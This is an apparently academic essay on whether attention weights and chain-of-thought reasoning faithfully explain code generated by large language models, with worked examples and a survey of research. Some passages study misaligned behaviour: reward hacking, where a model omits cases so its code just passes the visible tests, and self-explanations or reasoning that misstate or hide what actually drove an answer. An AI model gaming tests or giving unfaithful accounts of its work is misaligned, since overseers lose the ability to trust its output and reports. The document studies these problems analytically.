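# Must Explanations of Large Language Models Be Faithful? Attention and Chain of Thought as Explanations of Generated Code

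## What attention, chain of thought and fidelity mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and many such models can continue an English description of a task with a working computer program. The program comes with no account of how the model produced it, and people often use attention weights or a chain of thought as an explanation instead. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much one position in the text draws on another. A chain of thought is reasoning in ordinary language that the model writes before its answer.

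Whether attention or chain of thought explains a generated program depends on what an explanation has to do. One possible requirement is fidelity, also called faithfulness, which means that the explanation accurately describes what produced the output. This is hard to achieve, and it isn't obvious that every user needs it. A researcher who wants to know whether the model worked out a solution or copied one needs a faithful explanation, but a programmer who wants to know what a function does may be satisfied with an account that has nothing to do with the network.

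### From a description to a program

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes the model's basic operation as predicting how probable each token is, given the text around it. To generate text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token of a program therefore becomes part of the input for every token after it.

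In the usual research setting, the prompt contains the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, a function that should check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. CodeGen-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion adjustable parameters, completed the function with a loop that subtracts each number from the next, returns True as soon as a difference is below the threshold, and otherwise returns False.

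This looks reasonable and works on lists in ascending order, but it is wrong. For the list [3, 1] and a threshold of 0.5, the difference is −2, which is below 0.5, so the function returns True even though the numbers are 2 apart.

Researchers score such code by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test calls the function with a chosen input and checks the result. The OpenAI team wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. They preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution because many different programs can solve the same problem. BLEU, a common measure of textual overlap, often gave wrong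 programs higher scores than correct ones.

Because software usually picks tokens partly at random, one prompt can yield many different programs. The standard score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

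C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains only failures. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the success rate, so a problem with 58 passing samples out of 200 has a pass@1 of 0.29. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Three years later Kou and colleagues cited 84 percent for GPT-4.

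*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that these scores are only as reliable as the tests. The faulty function above would pass a set of tests that used only ascending lists. Even a perfect set of tests measures only the program, so two models with the same pass@1 may have reached their programs in different ways.

### Attention weights

Present-day language models use the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position and updates these vectors in stages. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions.

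From each position's vector the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of positions, a dot product that is large when the query and key point the same way. Vectors with more entries give larger dot products, so the scores are divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. This keeps them in a range where training works well. The softmax function then converts each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. If a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, its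 attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so that each prediction depends only on what precedes it.

An attention head is one such computation, with its own learned way of producing queries, keys and values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, combines their results, and then transforms each position's vector separately in a feed-forward step. The next layer repeats the procedure on the new vectors. So from the second layer on, a weight on the position of the word "closer" applies to a vector that already contains information from other words.

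A model computes many sets of attention weights as it writes a piece of code, so there is no single set to read off. The generating half of the 2017 transformer had 6 layers with 8 heads each, so 48 heads attended over the text produced so far. To write a function of 60 tokens, a model of that size would compute 48 × 60 = 2,880 rows of weights, each spread over all the preceding text. Later models are far larger. Getting one importance score per word of the description requires merging these rows, and Kou and colleagues found no consensus on how to do it. Some studies add up all heads in all layers, while others use only the first layer.

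They also use "model attention" more broadly than the formula defines it, to mean any feature attribution, which is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Some attribution methods use perturbation instead of attention weights. They delete or replace words in the description and measure how the output changes, which requires no access to the inside of the model.

Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention would make models easier to interpret, and noticed that many heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. The weights are part of the computation, but only experiments can show whether a large weight has a large influence on the output.

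### Chain of thought

Early prompts for language models paired example questions with bare answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added worked steps between the two. In its standard illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer, but when the example spelled out its arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With only eight worked examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best result then known on a benchmark of mathematical word problems.

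Two control experiments in that paper help show what the written steps do. In one, the model produced a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra tokens without any content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both versions performed about as well as no reasoning, so the content of the steps and their place before the answer both mattered. This fits how generation works, since the steps, once written, are input to the tokens that follow. A chain of thought therefore differs from an explanation requested after the code is written, which cannot have helped to produce the code.

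Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. They also read 50 chains that had led to correct answers and found 48 logically and mathematically sound. Checking the soundness of the text does not show whether the model depended on each step, or on something the text omits.

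Reasoning models get this habit from training that rewards them for reaching correct answers after writing at length, whereas prompting leaves the network unchanged. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this training unusually openly. For a first version called R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 responses to each question, scored them, and adjusted the network to make responses with above-average scores more likely. The score rewarded a correct final answer, which for programming problems meant code that passed a set of test cases, and the right format, with the reasoning inside designated markers and the answer after it. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

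R1-Zero learned to write hundreds to thousands of tokens before answering, including checks and changes of direction, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the reasoning of the released model, R1, more readable, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, accepting a slight loss of performance. Another reward, for harmlessness, covered both the reasoning and the answer. None of these rewards measured whether the reasoning accurately described how the model got its answer, though the reward for correct answers may favour reasoning that the model uses.

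A self-explanation is an account, in words, that a model gives of its own output. A chain of thought is one kind. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, list two others: a model may name the input words that mattered most, or state how its answer would change if the input were different.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Most researchers start from the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, still uses these definitions and warns that a fluent explanation may miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

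An explanation can be convincing or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component trained on human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. The text will sound right because it imitates those explanations, but nothing makes it reflect how the model reached its decisions. They conclude that human judges cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't know how the model reached its decision, and so can report only whether the explanation is convincing.

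They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. A method might still be faithful enough for some tasks or regions of inputs but not for others.

"Fidelity" has an older and narrower use. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used decision trees, which are charts of successive tests on the input, to imitate neural networks. Their algorithm queried a network and fitted a tree to its outputs. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network gave the same classification, and measured between 85.7 and 95.9 percent in four domains. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, since a tree that matched its network on every test case, including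 the mistakes, would have perfect fidelity. On data about heart disease, the network was right in 84.5 percent of cases and the tree in 81.8 percent, while the two agreed in 94.1 percent.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, kept this sense of the word for any simple surrogate that imitates a complex model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already relaxed the requirement. Their method, LIME, perturbs a single input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple surrogate that needs to match the model only near that input. They thought an explanation often could not be completely faithful unless it was a full description of the model.

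### Computation and behaviour

Requiring an explanation to predict the right outputs is weaker than requiring it to describe the reasoning process accurately. Suppose a program finds the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by calculating n(n + 1)/2, and someone explains that it adds the numbers one at a time. The explanation predicts the right output for every n, such as 5,050 for n = 100. It has fidelity to behaviour because it correctly predicts what the program does on related inputs. It lacks fidelity to computation because the program never performs the steps it describes.

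Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also distinguish "behavioural" from "explanatory" faithfulness, and credit the distinction to Ayonrinde and Jaburi. For an explanation to have explanatory faithfulness, its intermediate steps must match the intermediate values inside the network, layer by layer, over some stated range of inputs. An explanation that got every component right in this way would also predict the outputs, but the sum shows that an explanation can predict the outputs without getting the components right. The sum also counts against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the evaluation literature, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

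Fidelity to behaviour has the practical advantage that anyone who can run the model can test it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build their whole definition on it: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Imagine a model that assesses two patients for heart disease, identical except for age, and gives different answers. Age evidently mattered, and a faithful explanation of either answer should mention it. Other researchers call this property simulatability. To measure it, Mayne and colleagues let a second model predict the first one's answers with and without the explanation, and compute

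gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 0.25. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 on medical, business and moral questions. None of the questions involved programming.

The test also catches individual failures. GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, so the stated principle did not predict its choices, whatever happened inside the network. A success on this test would have shown less, because an explanation can predict every answer and still be wrong about the steps, like the story about adding numbers one at a time.

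### What "explaining code" can mean

Someone who asks for an explanation of the faulty function from CodeGen may want to know what it does, why it is correct, or why the model wrote it. The function subtracts each number from the next one and returns True at the first difference below the threshold. An argument that it is correct works only for ascending lists, where the two closest numbers must be neighbours. The model may have written it because the word "closer" in the description led to a subtraction, or because the training data contained many loops over neighbouring items.

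A programmer can check claims about what the function does, or whether it is correct, from the function alone, by reading it, running it or proving something about it. These checks would be the same if a person had written the function. The question of fidelity to the model arises only for claims about why the model wrote the function, because only those are claims about the model.

A single sentence can serve all these purposes. Suppose a chain of thought includes the remark that the list is sorted, so comparing neighbours is enough. This fails as a justification because the description doesn't specify that the list is sorted, but it might be an entirely true report of what led the model to write that loop. A model can also give a correct proof for code that it produced in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want evaluations of faithfulness to ignore human-provided correct answers.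 A faithful explanation of a faulty function has to include the reasoning that produced the fault, so an evaluator who marks it down for bad reasoning is measuring plausibility.

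## Arguments over whether an explanation must be faithful

Faithfulness is at issue only for claims about why a model wrote something. Researchers disagree about whether users need such claims and how much error users can accept in them. Their answers depend a good deal on which users they have in mind. Researchers who insist on faithfulness tend to write about doctors and judges, while those who would relax the requirement tend to write about students and spreadsheet users. Programming includes both kinds of use.

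### Fidelity as a minimum

Liao and Vaughan, who study how people interact with AI systems, want every explanation to be at least "relatively faithful" to how the model actually works, and also to make sense to its audience and serve that audience's purpose. They expect the necessary degree of faithfulness to vary; for example, someone debugging or adapting a language model may need a more faithful explanation than an ordinary user does when little is at stake.

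They insist on a minimum of faithfulness because false explanations can do harm. People sometimes trust a model more because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains, so a false one that nobody scrutinises may be worse than none. Language models increase the danger because they produce a fluent explanation whenever someone asks for one. Liao and Vaughan cite a test of an early GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues. The model translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun, and explained that the masculine is the default when the English leaves the gender open. It then listed "teacher" among the professions whose default form is feminine. In a new session, the model translated "The teacher is here" with a masculine noun, and explained that the masculine is the default. Each explanation is convincing alone, but they can't both describe a rule that the model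 follows.

Agarwal and colleagues reply directly to this minimum, arguing that the value of each criterion depends on the application. In one example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and attributes the prediction to white blood cell count and serotonin level, when it actually relied on the number of days since the last appointment. Faithfulness is essential here because a doctor who believes the explanation may accept a worthless prediction. In another example, a student asks for the value of 5!. If the model memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would be that it did so, which teaches the student nothing. Showing that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would help the student more.

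The factorial is a weaker counterexample than it looks. The multiplication explains why 5! equals 120, which is a fact about arithmetic, and becomes unfaithful only if someone presents it as an account of what the model did. The student's case therefore shows that some people don't need an explanation of the model, not that such an explanation may be false. Liao and Vaughan could accept this, since they allow that truthful justifications can be useful and ask researchers to state clearly which type of explanation they are offering.

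The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has put the demand into more formal terms. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should

- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes,
- make them understandable to the intended audience,
- correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process, and
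- operate only under the conditions it was built for, and with sufficient confidence.

They call the third principle "explanation accuracy". Without it, a system could satisfy the first two with an intelligible explanation unrelated to how it worked. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. A bank's system might turn down the wrong applicant and still give an accurate explanation of why it did so.

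The NIST requirement applies only to systems that are meant or required to be explainable, and Phillips and colleagues accept that many systems may not need explanations. It also lets the level of detail vary. A tornado alert gives its reason in two words because more would slow people down, whereas someone debugging a system may want a long report on its internal steps. In 2021 there was no agreed way to measure whether a system met the requirement, since researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues also found that earlier writers disagreed about how to weigh accuracy against intelligibility, but left that balance to depend on the context.

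### How faithful an explanation can be

Complete fidelity may be impossible. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow, and she usually uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates it. An explanation that matched everything the black box computes would equal the black box, so people could use the explanation alone. Any other explanation must misrepresent the original somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it.

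Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race can reproduce much of the behaviour of a model that never receives race as an input. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a model. The imitation would then be faithful to the model's behaviour but not to its computation, a difference that matters to the defendant. Rudin would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

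Her solution is to avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions. She reports that a model with three readable rules about age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Programmers don't have this option, because nobody has a model that simple that can write software. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. Researchers had made that claim about attention before experiments cast doubt on it.

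Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also counts omissions as errors. The statement "This model never receives the defendant's race" omits nearly everything about a model and may still be true. The argument works well against an imitation that gives an answer for every input, because some of those answers will be wrong, but less well against a statement that answers one question about the model.

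The 90 percent figure is also less of a problem if the imitation fails only on a recognisable type of input, because it is then safe to use on the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading fidelity by degrees, which would let researchers call such a method "sufficiently faithful" for practical use. However, they left the formal criteria to others, and researchers can't judge whether a method is sufficiently faithful until they specify what it will be used for.

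Rudin's last step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the model, assumes that nobody can check the model's output in another way. That is reasonable when a judge has to predict today whether a defendant will be arrested next year, but not when the output is a program, because anyone can check a program by running it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues apply the stricter view to written reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, calling chain of thought "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". It isn't sufficient because the text can differ from the process that produced the answer. As for necessity, some of the methods they recommend examine the network directly, such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some of the network's internal values during a run and observes how the output changes.

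They wrote partly because many researchers present chain of thought as a way of making a model interpretable. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought did so, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would look for the fault in the wrong place.

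Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- **Soundness.** The steps follow correct standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.
- **Causal relevance.** The answer depends on the steps. If someone can replace an assertion with its opposite and get the same answer, the assertion was irrelevant.
- **Completeness.** The text discloses all the relevant causes. Suppose a model is adding the sides of a triangle, 5 + 12 + 13, and the prompt contains a false hint that the sum is 32. A model that copies the 32 without mentioning the hint has left out a cause.

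They count a chain of thought as complete even if it doesn't correspond one-to-one with the internal computation, as long as it gives enough insight into the model's reasoning on the task at hand. Their position is therefore closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's than their paper's title suggests.

The soundness condition is harder to defend. An accurate account of the reasoning behind a mistake contains bad reasoning, so it would count as unfaithful under the definition of Barez and colleagues, even though someone looking for the cause of the mistake needs that account. Their definition makes more sense as a standard for trusting a decision, which requires that the stated reasons be both good and the real ones. But when an explanation fails, a single verdict doesn't show which requirement it failed. The relevance test has a smaller flaw. If a model has two independent reasons for an answer, reversing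 either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test rejects both.

Barez and colleagues recommend keeping chain of thought for its "communicative benefits" and verifying it separately before treating it as evidence about the model. They count help with debugging among these benefits, while Liao and Vaughan list debugging as a use that requires more fidelity. These views are compatible because the fidelity needed depends on what someone is debugging. A reader can find a slip in the triangle calculation from the written steps alone, but to find a fault in the model, the reader needs to know that the model really used those steps.

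### The case for asking less

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it is a mistake to ask a model for a faithful account of itself. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the explanation comes from another run of the same next-token prediction. A faithful explanation would have to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activations behind the first output. If the model has no access to these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change both texts, but in Sarkar's view it still doesn't connect the explanation to the process that produced the answer. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

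This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a faithful explanation is impossible. When a transformer writes an explanation later in the same conversation, its attention heads use keys and values from all the earlier positions, including those where it wrote the output. These vectors are part of the computation that produced the output. The model therefore has access to some of the relevant information, but only experiments can show whether it uses it. The argument for suspicion is even weaker against a chain of thought, which is part of the input when the model generates the code.

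A self-description can also be accurate without any introspection, if training has made it match the model's behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training of this kind. They use a scoring function φ that looks at a self-description together with the model's outputs on related inputs. For a description of why two inputs led to different outputs,

φ = 0 if the description explains the difference, and φ = −1 otherwise.

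Training would push the average of φ towards zero. Pres and colleagues cite earlier work that used a similar objective to train models to explain how activation patching would change their outputs.

They also acknowledge the risk that a model might score well by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine this objective with ordinary training for helpfulness. Training can also raise the score by changing either the description to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the description. Both would make the description more faithful, but only the first leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

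Sarkar's argument still supports the sensible default that nobody should believe a model's account of itself merely because the model supplied it. His second argument doesn't depend on the impossibility claim. He says most users want help deciding whether the output is correct, how to fix it if it isn't, and whether they can rely on it. When a system turns a request into a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does is far more useful to them than explaining how the language model works, which may only confuse them. Human explanations are similar, since people rarely refer to their neural activity when they explain what they did.

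Sarkar's best-known example of harm supports this second argument better than the first. Lawyers in New York filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and could be found in legal databases. A faithful account of how the model generated the citations might have warned the lawyers, but they needed to look up the cases in those databases.

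Although Liao and Vaughan set a minimum, they share much of this human-centred view. They would judge any form of transparency by whether it helps people reach their goals, and they expect someone who generates poems for fun to need very little of it. In an earlier experiment of theirs, showing people the inner workings of a simple linear regression made them worse at catching its mistakes, apparently because the information overloaded them. That information was accurate, so being faithful isn't enough to make an explanation useful.

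Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an explanation is useful without being faithful. A system highlights parts of the input as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

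Jacovi and Goldberg use this case to show that better performance is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Someone who cares only about usefulness could accept that and still keep the system, but the highlighting helps only because it carries a hidden signal about whether the answer is right. Anyone able to build that signal could show it to the user directly. The highlighting would also fail if the user had a different goal, such as finding out which input words to change. An explanation's success at one task is therefore weak evidence that it will help with another.

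### Self-explanations as arguments

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe self-explanations as potentially "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", where actionable means that they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They want people to treat a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate, rather than as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. A medical system, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

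Herrewijnen and colleagues shift attention away from fidelity partly because they think the usual tests of it don't suit language models. Many of these tests perturb the input, but the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model may also still predict the sentiment of a review after every sentiment word is deleted. Repeated runs and harmless control edits can deal with much of the first two problems. The third is partly a success for the tests, because if a prediction survives without a word, that counts against an explanation that attributes the prediction to that word, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note.

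In the same section, however, they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability complements fidelity but cannot replace it. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to treat self-explanations as arguments. Suppose a model's explanation is that a drug allergy is unlikely because the patient's rash appeared before the first dose. The doctor checks the dates, finds them correct and agrees with the inference. Whether the timing of the rash influenced the model makes no difference to the patient, so the doctor can safely act on the explanation even if it is unfaithful.

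The two claims therefore conflict if neither has exceptions. If nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, explanations of doubtful fidelity are not highly actionable. But fidelity isn't always necessary for safety if people can safely act on an argument they have checked.

The claims fit together if the first applies only to people who rely on an explanation as evidence about the model. An auditor who clears a lending model because its explanations never mention age relies on them in this way, and so needs them to be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues include auditing and debugging among the uses of self-explanations, so they need the first claim for those uses and the second for the doctor. They never make this distinction explicit, and their conclusion obscures it by calling for moving beyond plausibility and fidelity as the primary objectives.

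Even for the doctor, the argument view works only if someone can check the argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. An argument can also mislead by omitting the decisive fact, even if every fact it includes is true. A reader who can't check the argument has to trust the source, and then it matters again whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

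### One line of code, four purposes

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list `xs`, and gives one example: for [3, 1, 2] the answer is 2. The model writes that after sorting, the median is the element in the middle, and then produces this line:

```python
return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder, and Python counts positions from zero. The example has three elements, so the function takes position 1 of the sorted list [1, 2, 3] and correctly returns 2. For [4, 1, 3, 2], it takes position 2 of [1, 2, 3, 4] and returns 3, but the median is 2.5, the average of the two middle values. For any even-length list with middle values a and b, where a ≤ b, the function returns b, which is too high by (b − a)/2 and is correct only when a = b. An empty list causes an error.

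A programmer can decide whether to accept or reject the code without knowing anything about the model. One run on [4, 1, 3, 2] is enough to reject it, though accepting a program takes more work because tests can miss a fault. The model's remark about "the element in the middle" may help, since it could lead the programmer to ask what happens when there are two. It would help just as much if the model had copied the line from its training data and made up the remark afterwards. Whether the code is wrong at all depends on what the programmer wanted, since Python's statistics library has a function, `median_high`, that deliberately returns the upper middle value. As with Sarkar's spreadsheet formula, the required fidelity is zero.

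Running the function shows that it fails but not which change to the prompt would help. Liao and Vaughan report that people want explanations from code generators mainly so that they can write better prompts. Here the programmer could add that lists of even length need an average, which would probably work whatever caused the error. When the right edit is less obvious, an explanation helps if it lets the programmer correctly predict what different edits will do. Perhaps the example in the prompt had an odd number of elements, and this misled the model. If so, an example with four elements should fix the problem.

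The programmer can test this by generating, say, 20 programs from each version of the prompt and running them all on [4, 1, 3, 2]. One from each would not be enough, because outputs vary between runs. The explanation has to be faithful to the model's behaviour, and only for prompts close to the original. If it is false, the programmer loses a few minutes.

**Predicting the next mistake.** This takes fidelity to behaviour over a much wider range. Three accounts of the faulty line all fit what the programmer has seen so far, but they lead to different expectations about other tasks:

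| Account of the error | Median of each group in a table, with no example in the prompt | Mean of a list, with no mention of empty lists in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats "median" as "middle element" | Wrong for groups of even size | No error expected |
| The model omits cases that the prompt doesn't mention | Wrong for groups of even size | Fails on an empty list |
| The model imitated the odd-length example | No error expected | No error expected |

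An explanation that picks out the right row is valuable even if the network's internal steps look nothing like it. φ measures this sort of agreement, as do simulatability tests. Pres and colleagues also describe a simpler self-description, in which the model outputs a probability q that it will get a task right, and researchers compare q with the share of correct answers over many runs. If the model outputs 0.9 and only 12 of 20 programs are correct, it is overconfident. Such a number can help the programmer predict how often mistakes will occur, but not where they will be.

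Relying on behavioural agreement is risky outside the range where someone has tested it. An imitation of COMPAS that uses race predicts well only while race is correlated with age and criminal history. Similarly, an explanation that fits a model's mistakes in statistics functions may fail for functions that handle dates. Knowing something about the model's computation would give the programmer a reason to expect the pattern to continue or to break.

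**Learning whether the model was gaming the tests.** Suppose that the prompt also contained the tests, and that every test used a list of odd length. The faulty line passes them all. The model may have produced a common short idiom without being influenced by the tests. Or the tests may have led it to leave out a step for even lengths that it would otherwise have included, because the shorter code was enough to pass. The second would be reward hacking. The line of code is the same either way, so running it cannot show which happened.

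Running the model again with the tests hidden gives some evidence. If its code then usually handles even lengths, seeing the tests made a difference. But the model may have innocently treated the tests as part of the specification, as it may have treated the example in the prompt, and concluded that only odd lengths mattered. To distinguish this from gaming, the programmer needs to know what role the tests played in producing the code, which requires fidelity to computation.

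The explanation doesn't have to cover the whole network. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation can leave out most of the computation and still give enough insight for the task. But it can't leave out the role of the tests. The remark about the element in the middle would be equally convincing whichever way the model produced the code, and evaluating it as an argument about medians wouldn't show which way the model used.

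The answer also affects the first purpose. A programmer who learns that a model fits its code to the tests it is given has a reason to withhold some tests and to give less weight to passes on the rest.

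## Experiments on whether attention weights explain a model's output

A programmer who wants to know whether the tests in a prompt shaped a line of code might look at the attention weights. The network computes them while it generates the code, not afterwards to justify it. But each weight belongs to a single step, and a word's influence on the output also depends on the rest of the network. Most experiments on whether attention weights explain a model's output have used models that classify text, such as film reviews or medical notes, rather than models that write code.

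### Why a large weight can have a small effect

An attention head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5. The first contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is more than five times as long even though its weight is a ninth as large.

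Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Many of its heads put large weights on a marker that separates two passages. The vectors multiplied by those weights were short, and larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). This may explain an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that changing the weights on the marker hardly affected BERT's predictions. A head seems to put its weight on the marker when there is no useful information to collect. Commas and full stops showed a weaker version of the pattern, and ordinary words showed almost none (−0.06).

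Even a weight on a long vector may point to the wrong word, because earlier layers have already mixed information between positions. In a prompt that asks for a sorted list, the closing full stop might collect information about "sorted" in the first layer. A later layer that puts a large weight on the full stop would then be using information that came from "sorted".

Attention weights also leave out much of what the network computes. Each layer adds its result to the vector already at a position, so information can reach later layers without passing through any attention weight. The feed-forward steps then transform every vector, and Meng and colleagues traced factual associations in GPT models mainly to these steps. If a code model recalls the name of a library function in the same way, the attention weights may show which words prompted the recall, but not where the name came from.

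Merging the heads and layers can also hide an influence. If one head gives a word a weight of 0.9 and nine others give it zero, the average is only 0.09, even though that one head may have mattered. Since there was no agreed method, Kou and colleagues tried twelve ways of computing attention in code models.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in an older kind of network, the BiLSTM. A BiLSTM reads a text one word at a time in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains the prediction faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

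For the first test, they compared attention's ranking of the input words with rankings from two other measures. A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a tiny change to an input word, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDb, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, its τ with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

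When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple component that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. This suggests that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement.

In the second test, they kept the word vectors fixed and changed the weights. One negative review had a large weight on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01, and found a set that emphasised "was" instead. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the weights often changed a prediction of diabetes,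 probably because a few specific words clearly indicated the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an easier test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. For each text, they set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

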